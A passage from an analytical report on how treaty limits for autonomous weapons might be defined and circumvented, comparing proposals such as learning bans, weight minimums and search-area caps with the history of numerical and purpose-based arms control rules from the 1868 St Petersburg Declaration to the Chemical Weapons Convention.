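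Lundgren and Wood argue for a pre-emptive ban on weapons that may rewrite their own programs, which they conclude would probably be illegal to use. They argue that a state cannot properly review such a weapon because it cannot establish in advance that using it would be lawful. The weapon might also violate the first Additional Protocol's rules against attacks that armed forces cannot direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects they cannot limit. However, Lundgren and Wood object to making learning part of the definition of an autonomous weapon, because that would settle the debate about all autonomous weapons in advance.

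The legal argument for banning learning in autonomous weapons is strongest when the learning can change what the weapon attacks. A drone that adjusts its steering to the wind might also count as learning, but engineers could set firm limits on the adjustment and test the drone at both limits. A blanket ban would prohibit this too, with little benefit to civilians.

Some proposals are narrower for this reason. One clause in the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* would prevent a weapon from significantly modifying its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". *Our policies*, from the Stop Killer Robots campaign, similarly calls for prohibiting weapons whose mission parameters could change during an operation without human approval. Its examples of mission parameters are the time and place of the operation and the type of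 target.

This wording would allow the wind correction, but it might also allow too much. If the test drone's target type is "tank", it could gradually learn to accept vehicles that look less and less like tanks. It would then attack different things, even though its official target type had not changed. The word "significantly" in the rolling text leaves even more room for argument.

A manufacturer could also move the learning out of the weapon. The drones would record data in flight, a computer at the base would retrain the software overnight, and an officer would approve the new version each morning. No drone would learn during a mission, but the fleet's behaviour could change every day. Software can also adapt without retraining, by storing observations and consulting them later, which a ban covering only changes to the trained model would not prevent.

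A ban on learning would still prohibit the most worrying part of the test drone's update, the learning function. But the manufacturer could comply by removing that function, and the drone could go on attacking people.

### A minimum size

One proposal would set a minimum weight and a minimum explosive payload for autonomous weapons, so that small weapons for killing people would be illegal. Russell's essay *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2022), in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts a meeting of supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons in late 2019 at the Boston home of the physicist Max Tegmark. They began to consider this compromise after making little progress.

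The proposed minimum size for autonomous weapons would rule out swarms of small ones. An autonomous weapon needs no pilot, so one person could launch as many as they could afford. Russell argues that a quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish could kill someone at close range with three grams of explosive, and that a shipping container could hold a million of them. He told the House of Lords committee that each might cost as little as a landmine, about £6. An attacker could also program them to select victims by age, sex or ethnicity. The limit would still allow the major powers to keep developing autonomous submarines, tanks and fighter aircraft. The St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 set a precedent by banning exploding projectiles below 400 grams.

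An inspector can check a size limit by weighing the drone, without reading its code. Russell told the committee that trying to contain the software was probably futile, so a ban should apply to the physical weapon. The aim would be to prevent mass production. An armed group could still convert a few civilian drones, but at that scale it could use human pilots instead.

Weighing a drone does not show whether it needs a pilot, however. A factory could build small remote-controlled drones and later make them autonomous with a software update. Russell suggested two safeguards. A treaty could require piloted weapons to have a physical gap between the onboard computer and the circuit that fires or releases the munition, so that new software alone could not make them autonomous. It could also require the number of piloted drones to roughly match the number of piloting stations. Both go well beyond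 a weight limit, and the first would make states redesign weapons that the ban does not otherwise cover.

The most obvious way to get around a minimum is to build weapons just above it. The Turkish Kargu-2, which Russell describes as the size of a dinner plate, carries about 1.4 kilograms of explosive, so whether a treaty covered it would depend entirely on where the minimum was set. A manufacturer could also pack small drones into a large carrier and argue that the carrier is the weapon. States could prevent this by applying the limit to each part that separates and attacks.

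Making drones smaller would not get around this rule, because a smaller drone falls further below the minimum. An article for the World Economic Forum (2022) put the size of a fully autonomous quadcopter at around 50 centimetres because of the computing and power it needed, and predicted that specialised chips would shrink this to a few centimetres. Falling prices are a bigger problem. If armies could buy hundreds of thousands of drones just above the limit, they would have the kind of swarm it was meant to prevent.

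Russell considers such an agreement better than nothing but far from ideal. It would in effect allow machines to decide whom to kill, and it would lack the moral simplicity that he thinks helped make the bans on chemical and biological weapons effective. He also expects constant pressure from manufacturers competing to make cheaper and more agile weapons, and probably a black market.

A minimum of 20 kilograms for all autonomous weapons would ban the 4-kilogram test drone even when it attacks only tanks. A minimum only for weapons that target people would allow that version and ban the one updated to target people, which fits the danger better. But the two versions differ only in their software, so an inspector could no longer tell which was legal by weighing them.

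### Caps on area, time and number of attacks

Many governments and campaigners already accept that an autonomous weapon should operate within some limits of space and time. According to Digital Watch's summary, *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* (2023), the GGE called on states to limit the types of target and the duration and scope of operations. The rolling text has similar language, but neither document gives figures. A fixed cap would set a specific limit, such as 25 square kilometres, one hour or one attack.

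An operator launches a weapon based on what they know about the area at that moment. The further the weapon travels and the longer it searches, the more things it may encounter that the operator did not expect. A cap on the number of attacks limits the damage if something has gone wrong, because a person must reassess the situation before the weapon can continue.

Armed forces could get around all three caps by dividing up the work. Ten drones could search ten adjoining areas of 25 square kilometres, or one drone could land and take off again to restart its hour. If each drone may attack once, an operator with a hundred of them may still attack a hundred times. A treaty could apply its caps to the whole operation, but it would then have to define "operation". Technology can also change what a cap permits. A faster drone searches more ground in an hour, and a more powerful warhead does more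 damage in one attack.

A cap on area has a further weakness, which a calculation with the test drone makes clear. The figures are invented, and the drone examines each vehicle once. The expected number of civilian vehicles that it mistakes for tanks is

E = d × A × p

where d is the number of civilian vehicles per square kilometre, A is the area in square kilometres and p is the false-match rate, the share of civilian vehicles that the software wrongly identifies as tanks.

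In a busy district with 20 civilian vehicles per square kilometre, the drone examines 500 vehicles. If it misidentifies 0.2% of them, it makes one wrong match on average. In a desert with 0.1 vehicles per square kilometre, the same drone examines an average of 2.5 vehicles and makes 0.005 wrong matches, or one in every 200 missions. If better software cuts the false-match rate to 0.02%, the average number of wrong matches in the busy district falls from 1 to 0.1.

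| Setting | Civilian vehicles examined | False-match rate | Expected wrong matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busy district | 500 | 0.2% | 1 |
| Desert | 2.5 | 0.2% | 0.005 |
| Busy district, better software | 500 | 0.02% | 0.1 |

A cap of 25 square kilometres applies equally to these three missions, although the expected number of wrong matches is 200 times as high in the busy district as in the desert. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong match is about 63% in the district and 0.5% in the desert.

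To lower the busy district's figure to the desert's, the treaty would have to cut the search area to an eighth of a square kilometre, which would be needlessly strict in the desert. The cap also doesn't adjust when software improves. With the better software, the drone could search 250 square kilometres of the busy district before one wrong match was expected. If negotiators had chosen 25 square kilometres because of the old error rate, the cap would now be a tenth of the area their reasoning would allow.

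The calculation omits several factors. The drone might examine the same vehicle several times in 40 minutes, and it could make a mistake each time. Errors also tend to cluster, so a false-match rate measured on one country's traffic may be far too low where farmers drive a tractor that resembles a tank. An enemy can also cause errors deliberately. Russell told the House of Lords committee that someone who knew the recognition software could print patterns on lampposts to make a weapon mistake them for tanks and attack them. A false match leads to an attack only if the drone still has a munition. A correct match can also kill civilians if, for example, a family is sheltering beside the tank.

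States could cap the expected number of wrong matches instead of the area. With a limit of 0.01 per mission, the drone could search 0.25 square kilometres in the busy district, 2.5 with the better software and 50 in the desert. The permitted area would therefore depend on both the place and the technology. But someone, usually the armed force that wanted to use the drone, would have to estimate the traffic and the error rate before each launch.

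## How have weapons rules based on numbers aged?

No treaty yet limits an autonomous weapon's weight, search area or flight time, so the best evidence of how such limits would age comes from older rules. Governments have written numbers into weapons rules since 1868. One American threshold for computers lasted about five months, while a rule on the iron content of landmines has not changed since 1996.

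### Exploding bullets

The parties to the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 agreed that, in wars among themselves, their troops would not fire any projectile under 400 grams that was explosive or "charged with fulminating or inflammable substances" (quoted in Finabel, 2026). The ICRC describes this as the first time states officially renounced an inhumane weapon.

*St Petersburg Declaration relating to Explosive Projectiles*, on lagen.nu, traces the ban to a bullet that Russian military authorities invented in 1863, mainly to blow up ammunition wagons. It exploded when it hit something hard. In 1867 they modified it to explode on contact with something soft, such as a human body. An ordinary bullet already puts a soldier out of action, so the explosion only made the wound worse. Russia proposed a ban, and a military commission met to decide where, in the words of the preamble in the ICRC's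 *Declaration Renouncing the Use, in Time of War, of Explosive Projectiles*, "the necessities of war ought to yield to the requirements of humanity". The commission set the weight limit at 400 grams, roughly the weight of the lightest artillery shells of the time, so that the ban covered explosive rifle bullets but not artillery.

Aircraft gave armed forces a new reason to fire small explosive projectiles. In the First World War, ordinary bullets did little damage as they passed through airships and observation balloons, so pilots loaded their machine guns with explosive and incendiary bullets far lighter than 400 grams. Later aircraft carried 20-millimetre cannon, whose shells weigh roughly 100 grams. Crews fired them to destroy machines, a purpose that nobody had considered in 1868.

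Governments never repealed the Declaration or changed its 400-gram limit, although its last paragraph had left room for a further agreement when science improved weapons. In 1923 a commission of jurists in The Hague drafted rules of air warfare that would have permitted the use of explosive projectiles by or against aircraft, even for parties to the Declaration. States never adopted the draft, but their air forces used explosive projectiles anyway. The rule in the ICRC's 2005 study of customary law has no weight limit. It prohibits the use against people of bullets that explode within the human body. The Declaration's humanitarian aim still has legal force, but the limit no longer determines what an air force may fire.

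### Fast computers

The United States has long required a licence to export powerful computers to certain countries. In the 1990s it measured their performance in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), which officials calculated from a machine's hardware. *Export Controls* (2000), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, explains that the government controlled these exports because fast computers make weapons cheaper and quicker to design and test. The government wanted to keep its military lead over potential adversaries, but it also wanted American companies to sell computers abroad.

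Commercial machines soon overtook each limit. GAO told Congress in 1998 that the United States was still controlling computers of only 195 MTOPS in 1993. In January 2001, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001) put the sixth revision into effect, with a limit of 85,000 MTOPS for countries such as China and Russia. The president announced a seventh revision a year later.

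| Date | Threshold (MTOPS) | Exports covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 195 | General |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | General |
| January 1996 | 2,000 for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian buyers | Countries such as China and Russia |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | The same countries |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | The same countries |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | The same countries |

The last figure is about 974 times the first, so the threshold doubled roughly every ten months.

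Buyers could also get around the limit by linking ordinary computers into a cluster. Engineers had reached about 70,000 MTOPS this way by 1999, when the government still required licences for single machines far slower than that. GAO concluded in 2000 that controls on individual computers were ineffective. Government and industry experts also told GAO that MTOPS was an invalid measure because it did not account for clusters or new processor designs.

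Some officials thought the number still had value. Staff at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory told GAO that a cluster was harder to operate than to build, because engineers had to do by hand much of what a manufacturer's software would normally do. A Defense Department analysis in October 2001 found that clusters did not match a single high-performance machine. The State Department disagreed and thought effective control was no longer possible.

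When a limit is easy to update, officials may raise it to suit exporters before technology has made it obsolete. In *Export Controls* (2002), GAO examined the government's claim that servers of about 190,000 MTOPS would be widely available in early 2002. GAO contacted the ten companies the government had named and found that only Unisys was making such a server. The claim had come from industry, and a coalition of computer companies had asked for a higher limit the previous August. The law required the president to analyse the military uses of the newly permitted computers and their effect on national security, but GAO found little analysis of either.

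Other governments later accepted the new figure. The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export control forum, revised their control list in December 2002, and the United States raised its general control level from 28,000 to 190,000 MTOPS to match, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003). In February 2006 the president replaced the unit as well. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) describes the new unit, "weighted teraflops", which came with a new formula and threshold.

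### Missiles and drones

Seven governments founded the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in 1987 as a voluntary arrangement to restrain missile exports. Its 35 members apply a "strong presumption to deny" exports in its most sensitive class, Category I. That class includes any complete missile or drone that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres.

Both figures were based on nuclear weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance* (2021), the founders considered 500 kilograms the minimum weight of a first-generation nuclear warhead and 300 kilometres the minimum distance for a strategic strike. In 1992 members extended the regime to delivery systems for chemical and biological weapons, which can be much lighter. Members then had to judge what an importer intended to do with a missile as well as what the missile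 could carry, which the Arms Control Association considers a harder and more subjective task.

The numbers have worked fairly well for ballistic missiles. The Arms Control Association credits the regime with slowing or stopping several programmes, including the Condor II missile of Argentina, Egypt and Iraq. It did not stop Iran, North Korea or Pakistan. But a simple nuclear warhead is still heavy, and a rocket that can carry one 300 kilometres is still difficult to build.

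Drones made the same numbers much less useful. The American MQ-9 Reaper meets the definition of Category I, but it is a slow aircraft that armed forces use for surveillance and conventional strikes. In *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports*, Ford (2020), then an assistant secretary of state, described the regime as "gravely out of date" for many drones. He argued that it shut members out of a growing market while other countries sold whatever they liked. He also argued that even wise standards work less well over time if they depend on fixed technological parameters.

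The definition also left out armed drones that matter a great deal in war. Turkey belongs to the MTCR, but its best-known export, the Bayraktar TB2, carries far less than 500 kilograms and so falls outside Category I. This is not a fault in a rule about nuclear delivery, but it shows that payload is a poor measure of a drone's importance in a conventional war.

In 2018 the United States proposed easier treatment for drones with a maximum speed below 800 kilometres an hour, while keeping the strict rule for cruise missiles. Members discussed the proposal for more than two years but did not adopt it, because they decide by consensus and some objected. In July 2020 the United States adopted the speed limit on its own. Ford argued that this was consistent with the regime, since a presumption of denial is not a prohibition and each government makes the final decision.

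The Biden administration kept the policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025), and the second Trump administration went further. Since 15 September 2025, the State Department has reviewed drone exports case by case, much as it reviews exports of crewed fighter aircraft. Kuramitsu (2025), in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*, calls this a unilateral reinterpretation. The change cleared the way for Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 MQ-9s, Reuters (2025) reported.

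The MTCR's text still contains the figures of 500 kilograms and 300 kilometres, and the State Department still calls the regime an important part of its policy. But the figures no longer create a strong presumption against American drone exports. In 2018, the former State Department official Vann Van Diepen warned that relaxing the rule for drones could help justify relaxing it for conventionally armed missiles.

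Limits on flight time have aged even faster. Until August 2026, American national security controls covered civilian drones that could fly for 30 minutes and stay stable in gusts of 46.3 kilometres an hour. A civilian drone with the test drone's 40-minute flight time would have been covered if it could also handle the gusts. In January the Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged in *Streamlining Export Controls for Drone Exports* (2026) that the controls had not kept pace with the market, and allowed companies to export drones with less than an hour's endurance to most Wassenaar members without a licence. In August the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) raised the 30-minute threshold to three hours and dropped the wind test.

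The government kept stricter controls on drones with a range of at least 300 kilometres, and on short-range drones with certain thermal cameras, lasers or navigation equipment, according to the law firm Steptoe. Officials feared that an adversary could buy a cheap drone and remove the sensitive parts. China has also revised its controls, with a three-hour endurance threshold that took effect on 18 November (Chen (2026), in *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance*).

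### Computing power for AI

Lawmakers have recently applied a similar method to AI. Under Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, officials presume that a general-purpose model is capable enough to pose "systemic risk" if its developer trained it with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic calculations. The developer then has extra duties, such as testing the model and reporting serious incidents. Lawmakers had no agreed way to measure how dangerous a model might be, so they used the amount of computing instead. Developers can estimate this before training, and models trained with more computing have generally been more capable.

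That link weakens as faster and cheaper chips let more developers cross the threshold and better training methods produce the same abilities with fewer calculations. The threshold can therefore cover models that have become ordinary and miss capable ones below it. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that the threshold reflected the technology of 2023 and that tens of models would probably pass it within months.

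The European threshold was still 10^25 at that point, and the rules were due to become enforceable in August. The European Commission can change the number without reopening the whole act, and can also designate models below the threshold. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review among the Commission's priorities for the year. But Bertuzzi found that the Commission had not committed to an update, even though experts and EU governments had asked for one.

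President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That threshold ended with the change of government, when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California adopted the same figure in its own law later that year.

### Mines that a detector can find

A 1996 amendment to the CCW's protocol on landmines requires anti-personnel mines to produce at least as strong a signal in a common metal detector as a single 8-gram piece of iron. Manufacturers had begun to make mines almost entirely of plastic. Deminers could not reliably find these with ordinary detectors, so the mines went on killing and injuring civilians long after the fighting ended.

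Detectors have improved since then. Some combine a metal detector with ground-penetrating radar and can find mines that contain very little metal. A well-equipped team may therefore need less than 8 grams of iron, but the extra iron does no harm and still helps teams with basic equipment. It also costs almost nothing, so manufacturers have little reason to campaign for a lower minimum.

The rule allows armed forces to bring older mines up to the standard by attaching metal before laying them, so compliance depends on soldiers doing this in the field. The rule also does not cover anti-vehicle mines, and talks on new rules for them ended in 2006 without consensus.

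Governments have not changed the 8-gram figure. It seemed to matter much less after 1997, when the Ottawa Convention banned all anti-personnel mines for the states that joined. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left that convention between December 2025 and February 2026, but they are still parties to the amended CCW protocol, so any anti-personnel mines they now buy must meet its 8-gram detectability rule.

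### Cluster munitions

The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans weapons that release explosive submunitions weighing less than 20 kilograms each. It exempts a weapon with fewer than ten submunitions, but only if each one weighs more than 4 kilograms, can detect and engage a single target, and has electronic features that destroy it or make it inactive if it fails to explode.

Older cluster bombs scattered dozens or hundreds of bomblets over a wide area. Many did not explode and later killed civilians who picked them up or stepped on them. A few heavier submunitions that each seek a target should cover less ground and leave fewer duds. The text of the exception states this aim, which gives lawyers some guidance when a new weapon barely meets or barely misses the exception's limits.

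A limit on the share of submunitions that fail to explode would have addressed the danger from duds more directly, but that share was hard to measure. The Israeli M85 bomblet had a self-destruct mechanism and a failure rate of about 1% in tests, but investigators in Lebanon found a rate closer to 10% after the 2006 war. The United States nevertheless chose such a limit in 2008, when it announced that from the end of 2018 it would use only cluster munitions with a failure rate of 1% or less. It abandoned the deadline in 2017 because it did not have enough replacements. A cap on the test drone's expected number of wrong matches could have the same measurement problem, if the drone makes more errors in war than in tests.

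The German SMArt 155 and the French-Swedish BONUS artillery shells fit the convention's exception. Each releases two submunitions, which search the ground below them for armoured vehicles. The American CBU-97 bomb also uses sensors to attack vehicles, but it does not qualify because it releases 40 small warheads. The exception thus favours submunitions that select and attack their own targets, which are autonomous weapons in the sense used here. Its drafters accepted autonomy as a way to limit area effects and duds.

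The convention might cover some drone swarms. Suppose a missile released nine test drones, each weighing exactly 4 kilograms, over a battlefield. If lawyers treated each drone as a submunition, the missile would fail the exception, which requires each submunition to weigh more than 4 kilograms. A manufacturer could meet the weight requirement with a slightly heavier battery, but the drones would also need the electronic safety features.

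The convention's definition of cluster munitions has not changed, but many of the states most likely to use these weapons never joined, including the United States, Russia and China. Both Russia and Ukraine have used them since 2022. Lithuania withdrew in March 2025 because of the military threat from Russia, not because of the numbers in the definition.

### What made some numbers last

One explanation is that a number lasts if it tracks the harm itself, and fails if it is a proxy for a capability that keeps getting cheaper. The computer thresholds fit this explanation well. MTOPS did not measure harm, and officials used it to guess what weapons a country might develop. Flight time and AI training compute are similar proxies. The 8-gram rule tracks the harm directly, because it was meant to prevent mines that deminers cannot find.

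The other cases fit less neatly. The 400-gram limit was closely tied to suffering as long as soldiers fired rifles mainly at people, and it failed when they began to shoot at aircraft. Falling prices had little to do with that failure. The MTCR's numbers are a proxy for the ability to deliver a nuclear warhead, yet they have remained useful for missiles for almost 40 years. They failed for drones because a large payload no longer implied a nuclear purpose. The American limit on duds measured harm more directly than any of these numbers, but the armed forces could not meet it in time.

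A better test is whether new technology can break the link between the number and the harm, and what happens if it does. If detectors improve, the mine rule merely requires a few more grams of iron than necessary. A computing threshold starts to cover ordinary products as chips improve, and companies press governments to raise it. The mine rule probably lasted partly because it was cheap to comply with.

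A treaty's effect also depends on whether its numbers and other conditions define the ban or an exception to it. China's proposed ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons covers only weapons with all five listed features, so a manufacturer could escape it by removing any one. The cluster munitions convention starts with a broad ban and exempts only weapons that meet every condition for the exception. New designs are therefore banned by default, although the treaty's 20-kilogram ceiling leaves heavier submunitions outside the ban.

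This evidence is limited because it covers only six cases, and the cluster munitions convention is less than 20 years old. An unchanged text is also weak evidence of success when amending it requires consensus. The MTCR's payload and range figures have not changed, but the United States has largely stopped applying their strictest export restriction to drones.

Of the limits proposed for autonomous weapons, a cap on flight time looks the least durable, because batteries improve and the United States has just multiplied its endurance threshold by six. A minimum weight for weapons that target people has a firmer basis, because the amount of explosive that kills a person does not change, although falling prices would still weaken it. A cap on the number of attacks per launch relates more directly to the harm and does not depend on batteries or chips. But an armed force could get around it by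 launching more drones, much as engineers got around the computer controls by linking more machines.

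## How have weapons rules based on purpose aged?

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 defines a chemical weapon by what someone intends to do with a chemical. The convention contains many numbers, but none are in that definition. Two years later, governments adopted a protocol on blinding lasers that depends on what a weapon is designed to do. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons cite both as precedents, although a rule about purpose differs in several ways from a duty of human control.

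### A ban on any poison

Many poisons have ordinary uses. Phosgene killed thousands of soldiers in the First World War, and manufacturers now use it to make plastics. If negotiators had simply banned a list of chemicals, they would have had to forbid phosgene's industrial use or leave it off the list.

They avoided the choice with the general purpose criterion. Article II of the convention, which the OPCW (the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons) administers, treats toxic chemicals and their ingredients as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". A toxic chemical is any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes, whatever its origin. There are four groups of permitted purposes:

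- industry, farming, research, medicine and other peaceful activities
- protection against toxic chemicals, such as testing gas masks
- military uses that do not depend on a chemical's toxicity, such as rocket fuel
- law enforcement, including domestic riot control

The types and quantities must also fit the purpose. A laboratory that tests gas masks can justify a few grams of nerve agent, but not several tonnes. This makes purpose less subjective than it sounds, because an inspector can compare a government's explanation with its stocks.

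Like the cluster munitions convention, the chemical weapons convention starts with a broad ban and then makes exceptions, so it already covers newly invented poisons.

### Lists for inspectors

The convention also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, which determine what governments must declare and what inspectors may visit. The OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* states that the schedules do not define chemical weapons. The UK government's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016), a guide for factories, gives the thresholds.

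| Category | Type of chemical | Inspectors may visit if the plant handles | Minimum notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Former weapons and close relatives, with little or no other use | Any amount, at a declared production facility | 24 hours |
| Schedule 2 | Possible weapons or ingredients, with limited commercial use | More than 10 kilograms, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes a year, depending on the chemical | 48 hours |
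| Schedule 3 | Past weapons or ingredients that industry uses in bulk | More than 200 tonnes a year | 120 hours |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | Products of plants that could also make toxic chemicals | More than 200 tonnes a year | 120 hours |

The duty to declare starts at lower amounts. For a Schedule 3 chemical such as phosgene, the threshold is 30 tonnes a year, according to the *Threshold List of Chemicals under Schedule-3* from India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention.

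A factory that makes 5,000 tonnes of phosgene for plastics is therefore lawful, but it has to accept inspections. A factory that makes 100 tonnes to fill artillery shells violates the convention, even though it is below the inspection threshold. If a threshold became outdated, inspectors might visit the wrong factories, but no weapon would become legal. By contrast, a drone that falls below the missile regime's payload limit is exempt from the strictest export rule.

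### Novichok before and after the listing

On 4 March 2018, someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England, with a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War. A second exposure in nearby Amesbury that June killed one person. The OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) describes the chemical as "unscheduled" because it was on none of the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists.

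The agent was still a chemical weapon under the general purpose criterion because it was toxic and someone had used it to harm people. Britain accused Russia of either carrying out the attack or losing control of its materials, and Russia rejected the accusation.

The missing entry did cause practical problems. Kelle (2022), in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, recounts that the OPCW's scientific advisers considered Novichoks in 2011 but could not verify any of the published claims. In 2018 they still had no reliable public data on the agents' toxicity, medical treatment or detection. Costanzi Research explains that listing a chemical in Schedule 1 subjects it to strict declaration and inspection duties. The Wire reported that Alastair Hay, a toxicologist who attended the 2019 meeting, said the OPCW could now "keep tabs on these chemicals".

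Members can change the schedules without rewriting the convention's main text. A government proposes a change, the OPCW's director-general evaluates it, and the Executive Council makes a recommendation. If any member objects within 90 days, the matter goes to the full conference. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed two families of Novichok agents in October 2018, and Russia submitted a rival list. Russia objected to the first proposal, and Burundi objected to the council's rejection of Russia's list. After Russia withdrew one group of chemicals, the conference adopted both proposals by consensus in November 2019. The changes took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack in Salisbury.

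The two proposals defined the chemicals very differently. Each family in the joint proposal had a fixed core with four side groups of up to ten carbon atoms. Kelle gives a calculation for the number of possible combinations, leaving out ring-shaped groups and salts:

880 × 880 × 386,760 ≈ 3 × 10^11

There are 879 possible chains of one to ten carbon atoms. Two of the side groups can also be a single hydrogen atom, so each has 880 options. The other two are interchangeable because they are attached to the same nitrogen atom, so they can form 879 × 880 ÷ 2, or 386,760, different pairs. Russia's version of the same families allowed only one or two carbon atoms per group and covered seven compounds. Russia objected that the broad version might include chemicals with fairly low toxicity.

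The new entries covered 300 billion structures, but about two months after they took effect, in August 2020, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with another nerve agent that was not on any schedule. It combined features of one of the broad families with features of a single compound from Russia's list. The general purpose criterion still covered it. Kelle concludes that "no list, no matter how long and sophisticated, will ever be complete".

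Kelle also notes, as a weakness of the criterion, that officials have to know what someone intends to do with a chemical, and that non-chemists can find it hard even to tell whether a chemical belongs to a listed family. Lists remain useful for customs officers and factory managers, who need an answer before anyone has used the chemical as a weapon.

A broad definition does not end arguments about scope either. Navalny survived the 2020 poisoning but died in an Arctic prison in February 2024. Two years later, five European governments announced that their laboratories had found epibatidine, a toxin from South American frogs, in samples from him (Government of Sweden, *Joint statement by The UK, Sweden, France, Germany, and The Netherlands*, 2026). Russia denied poisoning him and argued that the convention does not cover epibatidine (Kyiv Post, *‘Absurd Insinuations’*). Its representative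 maintained that only the Biological Weapons Convention applies to toxins (Meduza).

Russia's argument is weak because Article II covers toxic chemicals "regardless of their origin", and Schedule 1 has always included two natural toxins, ricin and saxitoxin. But showing that the treaty applies does not make a government cooperate. In 2021, 45 states formally asked Russia about the first Navalny poisoning, and the U.S. State Department found that Russia had not substantively answered their questions. Any member can also demand a challenge inspection of a site in another member state at 12 hours' notice, but none had done so when the UK government wrote its guide.

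### Chemicals for the police

The exception for law enforcement has caused a longer dispute. In October 2002, Russian forces pumped an incapacitating aerosol into a Moscow theatre where gunmen were holding hundreds of people. The operation left 129 hostages dead, according to the US State Department (LatestLY, 2021).

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets police use riot control agents such as tear gas, which it defines as chemicals not listed in its schedules whose irritating or disabling effects disappear soon after exposure ends. But it permits toxic chemicals for law enforcement "including" riot control, so a government can argue that police may use stronger chemicals too. Fentanyl and similar drugs act on the central nervous system and can make people unconscious. A government could develop them as weapons and claim they were for the police. The United States suspected Russia and Iran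 of developing such chemicals for offensive purposes.

The OPCW's scientific advisers doubted that anyone could use these drugs safely as an aerosol. An anaesthetist can adjust the dose for one patient, but an aerosol spreads unevenly through a room, people react differently to the same dose, and police need it to work quickly. The advisers therefore found that the margin between incapacitating and killing someone could be very small (OPCW, 2021). They also concluded that the drugs are not riot control agents.

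Governments could respond by amending the convention or by agreeing on how to interpret it. In a proposal reproduced in Dando (2020), Russia called for defining terms such as "law enforcement purposes" and then formally amending the convention. Other members preferred a decision on interpretation. The OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021) declares the use of these chemicals as aerosols "inconsistent with law enforcement purposes". The conference adopted it by 85 votes to 10, with Russia voting against.

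Russia's envoy complained that the decision did not identify the chemicals it covered. He told TASS that there were about 10,000 of them, with uses in agriculture, medicine and other fields. The decision applies only to aerosols for law enforcement, so farmers and hospitals can use the chemicals as before. He was right that it contains no list, but a list would have brought back the problem with Novichok, since chemists could have developed a drug that was not on it.

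The decision also does not cover darts or injections, or affect other permitted purposes. Its reasoning depends on the current state of science, so the conference asked its advisers to keep reviewing the subject. If someone found a way to deliver a safe dose to everyone in a room, governments would probably debate the issue again.

The problem here was that a government could name a permitted purpose and carry on, not that the general purpose criterion had missed a new technology. This resembles the design-arounds that weaken numerical rules. Members took 19 years after the theatre siege to restrict this use of the exception, and they could do so only because the OPCW's conference can decide by vote. Under the CCW's consensus rule, Russia alone could have blocked the decision.

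### What the laser protocol stopped

The United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995), part of the CCW, prohibits the use of lasers that are "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, even if blinding people is only one of their combat functions. A manufacturer therefore cannot make such a weapon lawful by adding a rangefinder. States also may not transfer these weapons to anyone.

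In January 1995, the United States opposed a ban on blinding laser weapons. Its delegate Michael Matheson argued that the difficulties a ban would create for legitimate military lasers would outweigh any humanitarian benefit, according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*. Nine months later, the member states adopted the protocol by consensus. It banned only lasers meant to blind, so armed forces could keep almost every laser they already used.

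The weapons it stopped were close to entering service. Some were as small as a rifle, could blind a person from several kilometres away and were about to go into large-scale production, according to the Acronym Institute.

The protocol left a good deal lawful:

- Lasers may attack cameras, sensors and other optical equipment.
- A laser designed to blind someone looking through binoculars or a magnifying sight falls outside the ban, which protects only the naked eye and eyes with corrective lenses.
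- Armed forces may use lasers that temporarily dazzle people. The protocol defines permanent blindness partly by a number, vision worse than 20/200 on an eye chart.
- A laser with another legitimate military purpose may blind someone by accident, although forces must take all feasible precautions to prevent this. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the protocol specifically recognises this possibility.
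- States may still develop, produce and stockpile blinding lasers, because the ban covers only use and transfer.

The wording has aged well so far. Armed forces now have lasers that can shoot down drones, and the protocol did not need an amendment to allow them. Surgeons still use lasers on eyes. But it is hard to know how much the protocol has restrained armies, because they have found other lasers much more useful than blinding ones.

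Software could also make the words "specifically designed" harder to apply. Suppose a dazzling laser measured the distance to a person and reduced its power at close range to protect their eyes. If soldiers removed that setting, the laser could blind people. The protocol would probably cover the modified weapon, because its users would have redesigned it for a prohibited purpose, but nobody could see the change from the outside. An update that makes a drone autonomous would be just as hard to see.

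### The case for a precedent

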